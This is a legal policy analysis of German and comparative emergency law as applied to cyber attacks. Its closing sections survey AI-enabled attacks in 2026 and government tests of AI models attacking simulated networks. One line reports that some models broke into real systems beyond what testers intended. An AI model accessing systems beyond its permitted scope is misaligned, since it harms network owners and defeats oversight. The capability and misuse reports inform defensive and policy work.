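Disaster law covers help for the victims of a cyber attack, but other rules determine who may act against the attackers. Civilian cyber defence (Cyberabwehr) falls under the laws governing the police and other security authorities, while military cyber defence (Cyberverteidigung) follows the same constitutional rules as any other deployment of the armed forces. The Bundestag's defence committee and its commissioner for the armed forces oversee military operations, some of which need the Bundestag's prior consent.

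The legal scholar Kipker doubts that active measures fit the usual categories of police work and favours using the armed forces instead, according to a July 2026 paper on cyber defence by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages. Amthor thinks civilian authorities may lawfully take such measures too, and Barczak appears to agree as long as there is no state of defence.

The Länder have the main civilian responsibility because averting danger (Gefahrenabwehr), the core of police work, is mainly their task. Articles 30 and 70 of the Basic Law leave to the Länder whatever the constitution does not assign to the federation, and the constitution gives the federation no general police power. Some in the debate have suggested that the federation must have an unwritten power over cyber attacks. Most reject this because such powers exist only for matters that the federation alone could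 regulate, and they do not think active cyber defence is one of them.

Federal agencies therefore have only limited areas of responsibility:

- The Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt, BKA) may avert dangers from international terrorism if they cross Land borders, if no Land police force is clearly responsible or if a Land asks it to take over. Parliament could probably give it powers against cyberterrorism on this basis, but not against lesser attacks. Its other main role is to coordinate police work.
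- The federal police protect borders, railways and air traffic, and might be allowed to repel an attack on the railways' computers. The Federal Constitutional Court has ruled that they must not become a general police force competing with those of the Länder.
- The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) protects the federal administration's computers and has duties concerning critical infrastructure. Its defensive powers seem defensible, but powers to strike back at attackers would probably go too far.
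- The Federal Intelligence Service (BND) gathers information about foreign countries. Parliament can give it only tasks with an international dimension, and cannot make it generally responsible for internal security.

The target often determines who responds. If a gang attacked hospitals in three Länder, three police forces would be responsible, with the BKA coordinating them. If the same gang attacked railway signals, the federal police might take the lead. This division protects the Länder from a powerful national police force, but it slows the response when an attack spreads within minutes.

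### The cybersecurity law of 2026

The federal government has tried to strengthen the civilian side through ordinary legislation. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit* (2026), bill 21/6585 of 22 June, cites more frequent and more sophisticated attacks, hybrid threats and the lessons of the war in Ukraine. The interior minister presented the bill to the Bundestag three days later and described it as a switch from reconnaissance to defence and as the basis for active cyber defence (Dobrindt 2026, *Rede des Bundesministers des Innern, Alexander Dobrindt, zur Stärkung der Cybersicherheit*). Active cyber defence usually means intervening in the systems used for an attack, rather than only protecting its target.

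The law extends the powers of the BSI, the BKA and the federal police, according to the federal government's information page *Mehr Sicherheit im Internet*. The Länder raised concerns about its cost to business, and in July the Bundesrat asked the government to examine whether the total burden on companies was reasonable and whether they could receive support (Bundesregierung, 2026).

The Bundestag passed the bill on 12 November with the votes of the governing Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, according to *Bundestag beschließt Cybersicherheitsgesetz* (2026). The Bundesrat then approved it, the news agency dpa-AFX reported on 20 November in *Bundesrat stimmt neuen Befugnissen zur Cyberabwehr zu* (2026).

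This strengthens the lowest level of response, where the authorities can act without a declared emergency. They can act faster this way, but measures that reach deep into other people's computers could become routine. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages note that active cyber defence can affect the privacy of communications, the confidentiality of computer systems, the home and property, so any such power must be proportionate.

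The limits the paper describes apply to all three agencies, although it does not assess whether the bill is constitutional. The BKA would have a strong legal basis for acting against terrorists and a much weaker one for acting against an ordinary extortion gang. The criminal police officers' association BDK made a similar point in 2025. It argued that the Basic Law would not have needed amending in 2006 to let the BKA avert terrorist dangers if the federation's existing power to coordinate police work had been enough. A court may eventually have to decide how far the new powers can reach.

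### Can a minority block the higher steps?

The higher emergency stages require two-thirds votes, and ordinary legislation cannot change that. Graf von Kielmansegg (2026), in *Der Verteidigungsfall und sein Vorhof*, warns that parties on the political fringes could block these votes, and says that no constitutional or political solution has been found. Martinez reported for Reuters that the far-right AfD and the Left together won more than a third of the seats in the Bundestag, enough to block constitutional amendments.

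The arithmetic is similar for a state of tension or a state of defence. In the 2025 election, the AfD won 152 seats and the Left 64. The Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens won 413 between them, seven short of the 420 needed if every member votes. The AfD and the Left could therefore defeat a motion together, but neither could do so alone. If the Left stayed away, 413 votes would be well over two thirds of those cast.

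The two parties disagree about most things, so they might not vote together against a response to an open attack on Germany. A cyber attack makes joint opposition more likely, because the evidence about who did it may be secret or incomplete, and members could have honest doubts as well as political motives. The two-thirds rule exists to give such doubts weight. If a vote is blocked, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether the rule is working or a minority is preventing a necessary response.

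A government that lost the vote could still ask the Bundestag to release the laws it needed most by a simple majority, under the consent case. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, Graf von Kielmansegg has argued in an earlier commentary that the Bundestag could go on to release all of these laws one by one, while Mann and Mertins disagree. Releasing them all would come close to a state of tension without the two-thirds vote. Even then, soldiers would not gain the extra powers to guard civilian sites and direct traffic, which Article 87a reserves for a state of tension or a state of defence. Nor could the government treat a lost vote as a deemed state of defence, since that rule applies only when the responsible bodies are unable to make a finding at once, and here parliament would have refused to make one.

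Graf von Kielmansegg suggests that banning a party could be part of the solution. If the Federal Constitutional Court bans a party, its members of parliament lose their seats, and the remaining parties could reach a two-thirds majority more easily. But the proceedings can take years, so a ban would not help during a crisis. A ban must also be based on the party's own hostility to the democratic order. Using a ban to secure votes for emergency powers would raise the suspicion that the government was choosing its opposition.

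### Should the division of powers change?

The reform debate also covers the steps below the state of defence. In *Same same, but different*, the introduction to a series of articles, Groh, Nebel and von Rochow (2026) ask whether rules made for conventional national and alliance defence still work when threats come from many directions and often go unnoticed.

*Grenzen setzen in der Entgrenzung* (Grünewald, 2026) argues that existing rules leave a gap for cyber attacks. Grünewald sees the constitutional separation of internal from external security, and of civilian from military defence, as a structural obstacle when attacks cross every border. She proposes making the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) provisionally responsible for the first response. She presents this as a compromise that would protect basic rights effectively while respecting the separation of powers.

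The present rules often depend on facts that nobody knows in the first hours of an attack, such as whether the attacker is a criminal or a foreign army. Under Grünewald's proposal, a provisional responder could contain the damage and hand the case over once the attacker's identity became clearer. But someone would have to decide when the provisional phase ends, or the BKA could become the permanent national cyber police that the Basic Law was meant to prevent. On the prevailing view of federal powers, the proposal might also need a constitutional amendment. That would take two thirds of all members of the Bundestag and two thirds of the Bundesrat's votes, so the AfD and the Left could block it together.

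New powers can also fit badly with the old emergency rules. Frau and Näther (2026), in *Nicht genug und doch zu viel*, criticise a separate government bill that would let the intelligence services carry out operations as well as collect information. The bill refers to the emergencies in the Basic Law, but they argue it fails to connect them sensibly with the services' powers. If they are right, Germany could reach a higher level of emergency without officials being sure what it allows them to do.

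Anhalt-Bitterfeld gives some support to Groh's view that existing law is enough if the authorities practise using it. The district had enough legal authority to declare a disaster and call in soldiers within days, but rebuilding its computer network took months. A simultaneous attack on several Länder would be a harder test, because each would need the same few specialists and might have little help to spare for its neighbours.

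## Where do other legal systems set the threshold?

In several other legal systems, a government can declare an emergency over a cyber attack that would fall far short of justifying a German state of defence. The test in European human rights law is worded almost as strictly as Germany's, but judges have accepted that much smaller dangers meet it. The UK requires only a threat of serious damage, and in the US the president largely decides what counts as an emergency. Costa Rica declared an emergency in 2022 because criminals had broken into government computers. The powers that follow a declaration vary widely, however, so a low threshold does not always give a government broad powers.

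### The life of the nation

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including Germany and the UK. Article 15 lets a government derogate from (suspend) some of its obligations under the Convention in wartime or in another "public emergency threatening the life of the nation". A derogation only removes a treaty obstacle to emergency measures, which national law must still authorise.

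The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023) lists two further conditions. The measures must not go beyond what the crisis strictly requires, and they must respect the state's other obligations under international law. No emergency permits torture, slavery or punishment for acts that were legal at the time. The government must also tell the Secretary General of the Council of Europe what it is doing and why, and report when the measures end.

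The court defined such an emergency in 1961, in a case about Ireland, as an exceptional crisis that affects the whole population and threatens the organised life of the community. More detailed criteria came from the Greek case. After a group of colonels seized power in Greece in 1967 and derogated, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained to the European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the court did. In 1969 the Commission held that an emergency must meet four criteria:

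- It is actual or imminent.
- It affects the whole nation.
- It threatens the continuance of the community's organised life.
- It is exceptional, because the restrictions that the Convention allows in normal times are plainly inadequate.

The Commission found no such emergency in Greece. Later decisions have accepted governments' claims of an emergency more readily. A crisis in one region can be enough, as in Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, and it can last for many years. The court also accepted the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey as an emergency. In 2021, however, it ruled that Armenia had not shown that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan threatened the nation's life, even if they had involved violence.

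None of the four criteria requires armed force or an attacker, so the attack on the payment system could well meet Article 15 even though it might fall outside Article 115a. But one criterion, that normal measures must be inadequate, has no express counterpart in Article 115a. Under the Convention, a government facing even a very grave attack cannot derogate if ordinary restrictions would deal with it.

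### The Belmarsh case

The best-known dispute about this threshold began after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The British government wanted to detain foreign nationals suspected of international terrorism whom it could not deport because they risked torture in their home countries. The European Convention on Human Rights does not allow detention without charge on these grounds, so the government derogated from the right to liberty. Parliament passed the law in two weeks. The authorities detained sixteen people under it, some of them in Belmarsh prison in London.

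The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled on the detainees' appeal in December 2004. Eight of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency, two of them with considerable hesitation, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009). Lord Hope thought the threat of attacks was itself the emergency, although no attack was yet imminent.

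Lord Hoffmann disagreed. He accepted the evidence that terrorists might carry out serious attacks in Britain, but did not think such attacks would threaten "our institutions of government or our existence as a civil community". He thought the real threat to the life of the nation came from "laws such as these".

The majority still ruled against the government, finding the detention scheme discriminatory and disproportionate to the emergency. It did not cover British suspects, although intelligence suggested that more than a thousand people from the UK had attended training camps in Afghanistan in the previous five years. Foreign suspects could avoid detention by leaving for another country, perhaps as close as France, and continue plotting there. The law could also be used against people linked to groups outside the stated emergency.

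The Law Lords quashed the derogation order and declared the detention power incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. Such a declaration does not invalidate an Act of Parliament, so most of the detainees stayed in custody until March 2005.

Eleven detainees took their case to the European Court of Human Rights, where the British government, unusually, challenged the ruling of its own highest court. In 2009 the European court agreed with the majority of the House of Lords on both points. It rejected Lord Hoffmann's reading because it had accepted emergencies in earlier cases where the institutions of the state were in less danger than he required. It upheld the finding that the detentions were disproportionate, and found a violation of the right to liberty for nine of the eleven applicants.

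The court also interpreted imminence broadly. It held that a state does not have to "wait for disaster to strike", and that the government could reasonably fear an attack without warning at any time. A hostile intruder waiting inside a power company's network might therefore count as an imminent danger under the court's approach, but would rarely meet the German standard of near-certainty.

Lord Hoffmann's test is close to the German existential threshold, since both concern the survival of the political community rather than the number of casualties. In the Belmarsh case, his test would have ruled out any derogation over the terrorist threat as it then stood, whatever the measures. The majority's approach left the government free to try better-designed measures, and in 2005 Parliament replaced the detentions with control orders, which applied to both British and foreign suspects.

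Because judges give governments so much freedom to decide whether an emergency exists, this approach depends on judges examining the measures closely. The court found it "striking" that the UK was the only Convention state to derogate over al-Qaeda, but left each government to assess the danger to its own people. In *Derogations from the European Convention on Human Rights*, Wallace argues that states misuse Article 15 to derogate for long periods over entrenched problems. The court makes this easier by accepting emergencies that last for years.

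### Serious damage in the UK

The UK sets a lower and more specific threshold for emergency powers. Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* covers events or situations that threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, and war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The danger can be limited to one region.

The Act lists the harms that count as damage to human welfare:

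- loss of life, illness, injury or homelessness
- damage to property
- disruption of the supply of money, food, water, energy or fuel
- disruption of communications, transport or health services

The same list appears in Part 1 of the Act, and the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Explanatory Notes* (2004) describe it there as exhaustive. Ministers can add or remove disruptions of particular services only with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

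This definition avoids several of the problems that cyber attacks cause under German law. The attack on the payment system would disrupt the supply of money, so nobody would have to decide whether it amounted to armed force. Ministers wouldn't need to know whether a foreign state, a gang or a faulty update was responsible. They would only have to judge how serious the damage was likely to be, which officials can estimate much earlier than they can identify an attacker.

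Besides serious damage, the trigger requires that the emergency has occurred, is under way or is about to occur, and that emergency regulations are both necessary and urgently needed. The regulations can still count as necessary when existing law offers a way to act, if relying on that law would risk serious delay, checking whether it applies would take too long, or it might not work well enough. The last condition is easy for the government to meet, since almost any law "might" prove insufficient.

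The monarch makes the regulations on ministers' advice. If arranging this would cause serious delay, the prime minister or another senior minister can make them alone. Whoever makes the regulations must state what the emergency is and declare that the measures are appropriate, proportionate and compatible with the Convention.

Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including confiscating property without compensation, banning travel and assemblies, overriding existing laws and allowing the armed forces to deploy. They cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes, change criminal procedure or amend the Human Rights Act. The maximum prison sentence for breaking the regulations is three months.

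A government that wants to keep these powers for long must repeatedly seek Parliament's approval. Regulations lapse after 30 days at the latest, although ministers can make new ones. Ministers must present any regulations to Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. If Parliament is in a long recess, it has to meet within five days. The two Houses can also amend or cancel the regulations at any time.

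Judges have more power here than in the Belmarsh case. Emergency regulations count as secondary legislation for the purposes of the Human Rights Act, even when they change an Act of Parliament, so a court can strike them down for violating Convention rights. The government must also take into account the need for Parliament and the senior courts to keep working.

The government did not use the Act during the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the pandemic clearly threatened lives and health services. The Act's explanatory notes include an epidemic among their examples, so the threshold was not the obstacle. Ministers relied instead on public health law, which already provided many of the powers they wanted, and on a new Coronavirus Act, which Parliament had time to pass. In a fast cyber attack, ministers could lack both suitable existing powers and the time to pass a new law.

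### The American emergency that began in 2015

Under the US International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the president alone makes the initial decision whether to declare a national emergency. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", come wholly or largely from abroad, and endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy.

On 1 April 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over cyber attacks in Executive Order 13694, *Blocking the Property of Certain Persons Engaging in Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (Federal Register, 2015). He based it on the "increasing prevalence and severity" of malicious cyber activities from abroad, not on a particular incident.

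The order mainly freezes property in the US. The Treasury Secretary decides whose property to block after consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of State. The cyber activities behind a freeze must be reasonably likely to cause, or have materially contributed to, a significant threat to the country. They must also have a particular purpose or effect, such as compromising critical infrastructure, significantly disrupting a computer network, or stealing money or trade secrets on a significant scale for gain. The order also covers people who give the attackers money or technological support, and it bars foreigners who meet its criteria from entering the country.

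The sanctions thus have two triggers. The president's declaration makes them available, and a separate decision by the Treasury Secretary applies them to a particular person. Only the second decision requires evidence about that person. The Treasury does not have to warn the person first, because money can leave the country instantly.

Under the National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends on its anniversary unless, in the preceding 90 days, the president publishes a notice continuing it and sends the notice to Congress. President Trump cited this rule when he notified Congress of the latest renewal (*Report of the Continuation of the National Emergency That Was Originally Declared*, Congressional Record, 2026).

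That rule has not kept the cyber emergency short. Obama first renewed it in 2016 (Edwards, *President Obama Extends National Emergency on Foreign Cyber Threat Actors*, 2016). Trump's notice of 24 March 2026 was the eleventh renewal and extended the emergency into its twelfth year (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, 2026). Both presidents began their justification with the same words, that these activities "continue to pose an unusual" threat, though it is hard to call the threat unusual after more than a decade.

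Presidents have also added to the original order. Later in 2016, Obama's *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency* widened the sanctions, citing the growing use of cyber activities to undermine democratic processes. Four more executive orders have since relied on the same emergency, including Executive Order 14110 on AI, which Trump revoked in 2025. None of these steps required a new declaration. Once an emergency is in place, the threshold does little to restrain the president, and the statute's limits and scrutiny by Congress and the courts matter more.

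The US president can start an emergency alone. Congress can end it by a joint resolution, but the president can veto that, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers. In Germany, by contrast, starting a state of defence is harder than ending it.

The American cyber emergency is much less intrusive than a state of defence. It does not change the legislative process or the powers of the states, and its sanctions are aimed mainly at people abroad. These limits make an open-ended emergency easier to tolerate, though the effects can still be serious for people whose assets the Treasury freezes.

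### Costa Rica's ransomware emergency

Costa Rica declared a national emergency in 2022 after a single criminal cyber campaign. Hackers broke into the finance ministry's databases in April and then attacked other public bodies. President Rodrigo Chaves signed the emergency decree on 8 May, the day he took office, and it came into force three days later when the official gazette, La Gaceta (2022), published it.

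The attackers stole about 672 gigabytes of data and had published almost 97 per cent of it by mid-May, according to *Costa Rica declares state of national cyberemergency* (2022) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. INCIBE attributed most of the leaks to the ransomware group Conti. According to a Costa Rican presentation published by the Council of Europe, the attack disrupted the tax declaration system, put the platform that pays public salaries at risk, and caused problems with imports and exports after customs services went offline. The decree mentions losses but gives no figure.

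Costa Rican law allows the government to declare a national emergency in case of war, internal unrest or public calamity. The event must be unforeseeable, or foreseeable but unavoidable, and ordinary powers must be unable to control it. The constitutional court, a chamber of the supreme court, has told governments to interpret these conditions narrowly. It distinguishes a true emergency from mere urgency, where the authorities must act quickly only because of how they have handled the situation.

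The government argued that a cyber attack may be foreseeable in general, but that nobody can know in advance how large it will be or what technology the attackers will use. It therefore called the attack an unavoidable disaster and a public calamity. This argument is reasonable for a new kind of attack, but weaker if the attackers exploited a flaw that the authorities could have fixed. Many cyber intrusions succeed because systems are poorly maintained, so without the court's distinction a government could gain extra powers through its own neglect.

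The attack would not have met Germany's existential threshold. It disrupted tax collection and trade, but nothing suggests that parliament or the courts stopped working or that the state's existence was in danger. The powers Costa Rica activated were also much weaker. The decree put the presidency in charge of the response and let public bodies contribute to the National Emergency Fund. It also allowed the government to bypass some budget rules, subject to later accounting and review by the comptroller general.

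The national emergencies commission could then prepare a plan and allocate money for more than 20 public institutions, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rican Emergencies Commission With Green Light to Develop a Cybersecurity Crisis*. Suspending constitutional rights would have been a separate step, which normally needs the votes of two thirds of all members of the Legislative Assembly. Costa Rica could therefore declare an emergency over stolen data without making it easier to detain people or censor the press. Its declaration resembled the disaster declaration in Anhalt-Bitterfeld, but on a national scale.

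The decree's greatest weakness is that it has no expiry date. The government ends the emergency once the response, rehabilitation and reconstruction are complete, and needs a supporting technical opinion from the emergencies commission to do so. But the decree also covers work to prevent new attacks, which is never finished.

Officials kept using the declaration as a basis for longer-term policy. The Costa Rica News reported that the science and technology minister, Paula Bogantes, linked it to later security rules for 5G networks. The ministry, MICITT, also cited the 2022 decree among the legal grounds for a later decree on strengthening cybersecurity. These uses show how easily a response to one campaign can become part of ordinary government, though they do not prove that the emergency was still in force.

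### Do many small attacks add up?

NATO allies agreed at their Brussels summit in June 2021 that the impact of significant malicious cumulative cyber activities might, in certain circumstances, amount to an armed attack. An attacker who keeps every operation below the threshold therefore cannot be sure of avoiding a collective response. German courts have not yet decided whether the effects of several cyber operations can be counted together in this way.

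The allies deliberately left open how many cyber attacks would amount to an armed attack, over what period, and how closely related they would have to be. The North Atlantic Council would decide each case, and every ally would have to agree. If it found an armed attack, each member would have to assist the victim but could choose how. Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, the allies must report their measures to the UN Security Council and end them once the Security Council has done what is necessary to restore peace.

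Other emergency laws can also take a series of attacks into account. Obama based the US emergency on a trend, and the British Act covers a "situation" as well as an event. Counting attacks together makes sense when small attacks wear down the same hospitals or power grid until they can no longer cope. It is less convincing when a government adds up unrelated thefts and scans, because the total may not reflect any danger that emergency measures could remove.

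NATO's position could affect Germany's emergency law. Under the alliance clause, a series of cyber attacks might make limited emergency powers available in Germany even if no single attack came close to justifying a state of defence. That would depend on what NATO's council decided and whether the federal cabinet agreed.

| Rule | Threshold | Decider | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Convention on Human Rights, Article 15 | War or another public emergency threatening the life of the nation | National government, with wide discretion | No fixed limit | National courts and the European Court of Human Rights, which examine the measures more strictly than the emergency |
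| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security, with an urgent need for new rules | Monarch on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if time is short | 30 days, renewable; seven days after presentation if Parliament does not approve | Parliament can amend or cancel the regulations; courts can strike them down |
| US IEEPA | Unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad | President | One year, renewable without limit | Congress receives reports and can end the emergency, subject to a veto |
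| Costa Rica's emergency law | War, internal unrest or a calamity that ordinary powers cannot control | President and ministers | Until recovery is complete, with no fixed date | Constitutional court; comptroller general for spending |
| North Atlantic Treaty, Article 5 | Armed attack, possibly made up of many cyber attacks | North Atlantic Council, by consensus | Until the UN Security Council has restored peace | Allies report their measures to the Security Council |

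## What have AI-enabled attacks done so far?

AI-enabled attacks became much more common in the autumn of 2026, but none has come close to threatening a state's existence. Attackers have stolen data and disrupted office systems, including those of governments. No government or company appears to have reported that these attacks killed anyone, destroyed equipment or caused a long failure of an essential service. But AI models have gone considerably further in tests, and some have broken into real systems that their testers never meant them to reach.

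### From one campaign to a general rise

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes an early case in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the tool did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers succeeded against only a small number of their targets (Qasim, *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign*, 2025). This was espionage, like the theft of the Bundestag's data in 2015, and German lawyers would not call it armed force, regardless of how much of it the AI carried out.

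For most of the next year, AI models improved faster than attacks increased. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but by late September attacks had still not risen comparably, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

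On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-driven attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC linked the rise to agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets AI agents carry out much of an intrusion with little human help. Security professionals developed these frameworks to test their clients' defences. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruders a foothold for later use.

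Some of the clearest figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate had risen more than sevenfold. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the total doesn't show how many or how much harm they did.

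American agencies have given even less detail. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said in *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) that it had responded to "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure organisations. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected, according to Greig's *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (2026).

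On 5 December the FBI warned that attackers had been targeting several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. Its warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), uses the term "super intelligence" because an executive order tells US agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner (2026) explained in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI counts government and law enforcement as critical infrastructure, so the term does not refer only to utilities such as power stations and waterworks. The FBI described break-ins and data theft but did not name victims or give the number of incidents.

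According to *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026), Germany, Switzerland and Italy issued similar alerts about familiar attacks that now move faster and reach further.

### How much harm have they done?

One of the better-documented cases of AI-enabled disruption at a public body is the attack that the European Commission detected on 22 October 2026. Payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation services were reportedly out of order for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). Investigators found no evidence of a broad breach of staff data and knew of no ransom demand.

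A Commission spokesperson told reporters that the Commission itself had taken several applications offline as a precaution and had restored most of them by 19 November (Cameron, 2026, *European Union hit by 'AI-generated' cyber attack*). Nothing suggests that it stopped making decisions or proposing laws. The ransomware attack on Anhalt-Bitterfeld in 2021 arguably did more harm to the public, because it stopped benefit payments.

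In the US, the departments of Defense, Treasury, Transportation, Justice and Agriculture disclosed breaches within a few weeks, as did the CIA, the FBI and the federal courts. Greig lists these cases alongside CISA's warning, but most have no confirmed link to AI. Skinner reports that officials attributed most of the recent outages at American agencies and on Microsoft platforms to technical faults. During a wave of attacks, people may easily blame hackers for ordinary failures, and a government could make the same mistake when deciding whether to declare an emergency.

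Thieves stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October, the largest financial loss of the autumn. *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (Satter, 2026) describes the theft as part of what the security industry calls "Black October", but does not specify whether or how the thieves used AI. Despite its size, the theft did not stop ordinary people from paying for food or receiving their wages.

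Defenders caused some of the disruption. European governments took websites offline on 21 October after researchers used AI to find old flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. When officials switch off a public service, they harm its users, but that harm is weak evidence of how destructive the attackers are. A threshold based on lost services would have to account for such shutdowns, because otherwise a cautious government could meet it through its own precautions.

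None of these incidents would justify a German state of defence. The attackers destroyed nothing physical, so they probably did not use armed force, and no parliament or government lost the ability to function. The European Convention on Human Rights would not allow a derogation either, because the organised life of the community continued. Under the UK's Civil Contingencies Act, ministers would struggle to show that any one of these attacks threatened serious damage to health services or the supply of money. The wave of breaches at American agencies comes closer to what Costa Rica treated as an emergency in 2022.

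Criminals and state-sponsored groups have been using the same free tool, called ARTEX, and nobody has shown that they are working together. NATO might count their attacks together, which would make the harm look greater but leave no obvious opponent.

The shortage of specialists is one sign of wider strain. Reuters surveyed 16 firms in incident response, technology and insurance, and many said breaches rose by 30 to 100 per cent in October, though they used different periods for comparison. The Israeli company Sygnia turned away as many victims on 29 October as in the first half of the year, its chief executive told Satter. If a country's hospitals and power companies could find nobody to help them, each attack would do more harm. But these firms sell the help they describe as scarce, and *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* (Kobie, 2026) reports that not all security companies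 agree that they are struggling to keep up.

Some harm may not yet be public. The Commission confirmed the attack on it only after four weeks, when the press had already reported it, and said that publicity could weaken its defences. Other victims have the same reason to stay silent. They could hide the theft of a database for a long time, but a national blackout or a paralysed parliament would be obvious. The public record is therefore better evidence that no catastrophe has happened than that the smaller attacks were harmless.

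### What AI changes, and what is still unproven

The evidence is strongest on the speed of attacks. According to Greig, Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours. That leaves little time for a cabinet or parliament to meet, let alone establish who is responsible.

AI also makes attacks cheaper and increases the number of attackers. The NCSC attributes the falling cost largely to attackers combining free frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The FBI thinks ARTEX lets people with little technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks. Investigators could therefore, in principle, still find a person responsible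 for most of these attacks.

Such a tool is hard to withdraw once people have copied it. ARTEX became available in July and disappeared from the software-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. By 24 November, researchers had counted 8,427 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers, so the number of attackers is smaller, but the figures suggest that removing the software from its main source did little to stop it spreading.

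It is less clear whether AI lets attackers do anything new. CISA says the frameworks change neither the methods attackers use nor the weaknesses they target. The NCSC agrees. In its annual review chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. There may already be exceptions. Amazon reported in November that Chinese hackers had allegedly used a framework called Cairn to find a previously unknown flaw while breaking into universities in Asia.

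No one has measured how many of the autumn's attacks would have happened without AI. Breach counts can also rise because more victims notice and report intrusions, but this rise appears in several countries and in both official and commercial figures, so attacks probably did increase.

The NCSC mainly tells organisations that ordinary security still works. "Nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by following best practice, it wrote in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions may be stealthier. This is a serious argument against emergency powers, at least for now. A government that has neglected its own computers would struggle to show that normal measures are inadequate, as the European Convention requires. Costa Rica's constitutional court might also decide that the government had caused the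 urgency itself.

An attack that good practice could have prevented may still do great damage to organisations that did not follow it. The NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed, and in *Cyber chief* it predicts AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. David Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defensive systems are not yet reliable enough.

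### What AI models can do in tests

In government tests, AI models have carried out more advanced attacks than most attackers have been seen to achieve with them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks and counts how often a model completes a whole attack without human help. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a company network. It has stronger security controls than an earlier network, The Last Ones, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

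The table combines these results with AISI's April figures and later ones in Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Anthropic makes Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

| Simulated network | AI model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (small company, weakly defended) | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
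| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (company with stronger security) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run was $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

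The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that are meant to stop the public versions from helping with such attacks. No security staff were watching the network, so nobody could detect and stop the intrusion. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The result is good evidence that these models can get through a fairly well-protected network on their own, but it does not show how often they would succeed against a company that was defending itself.

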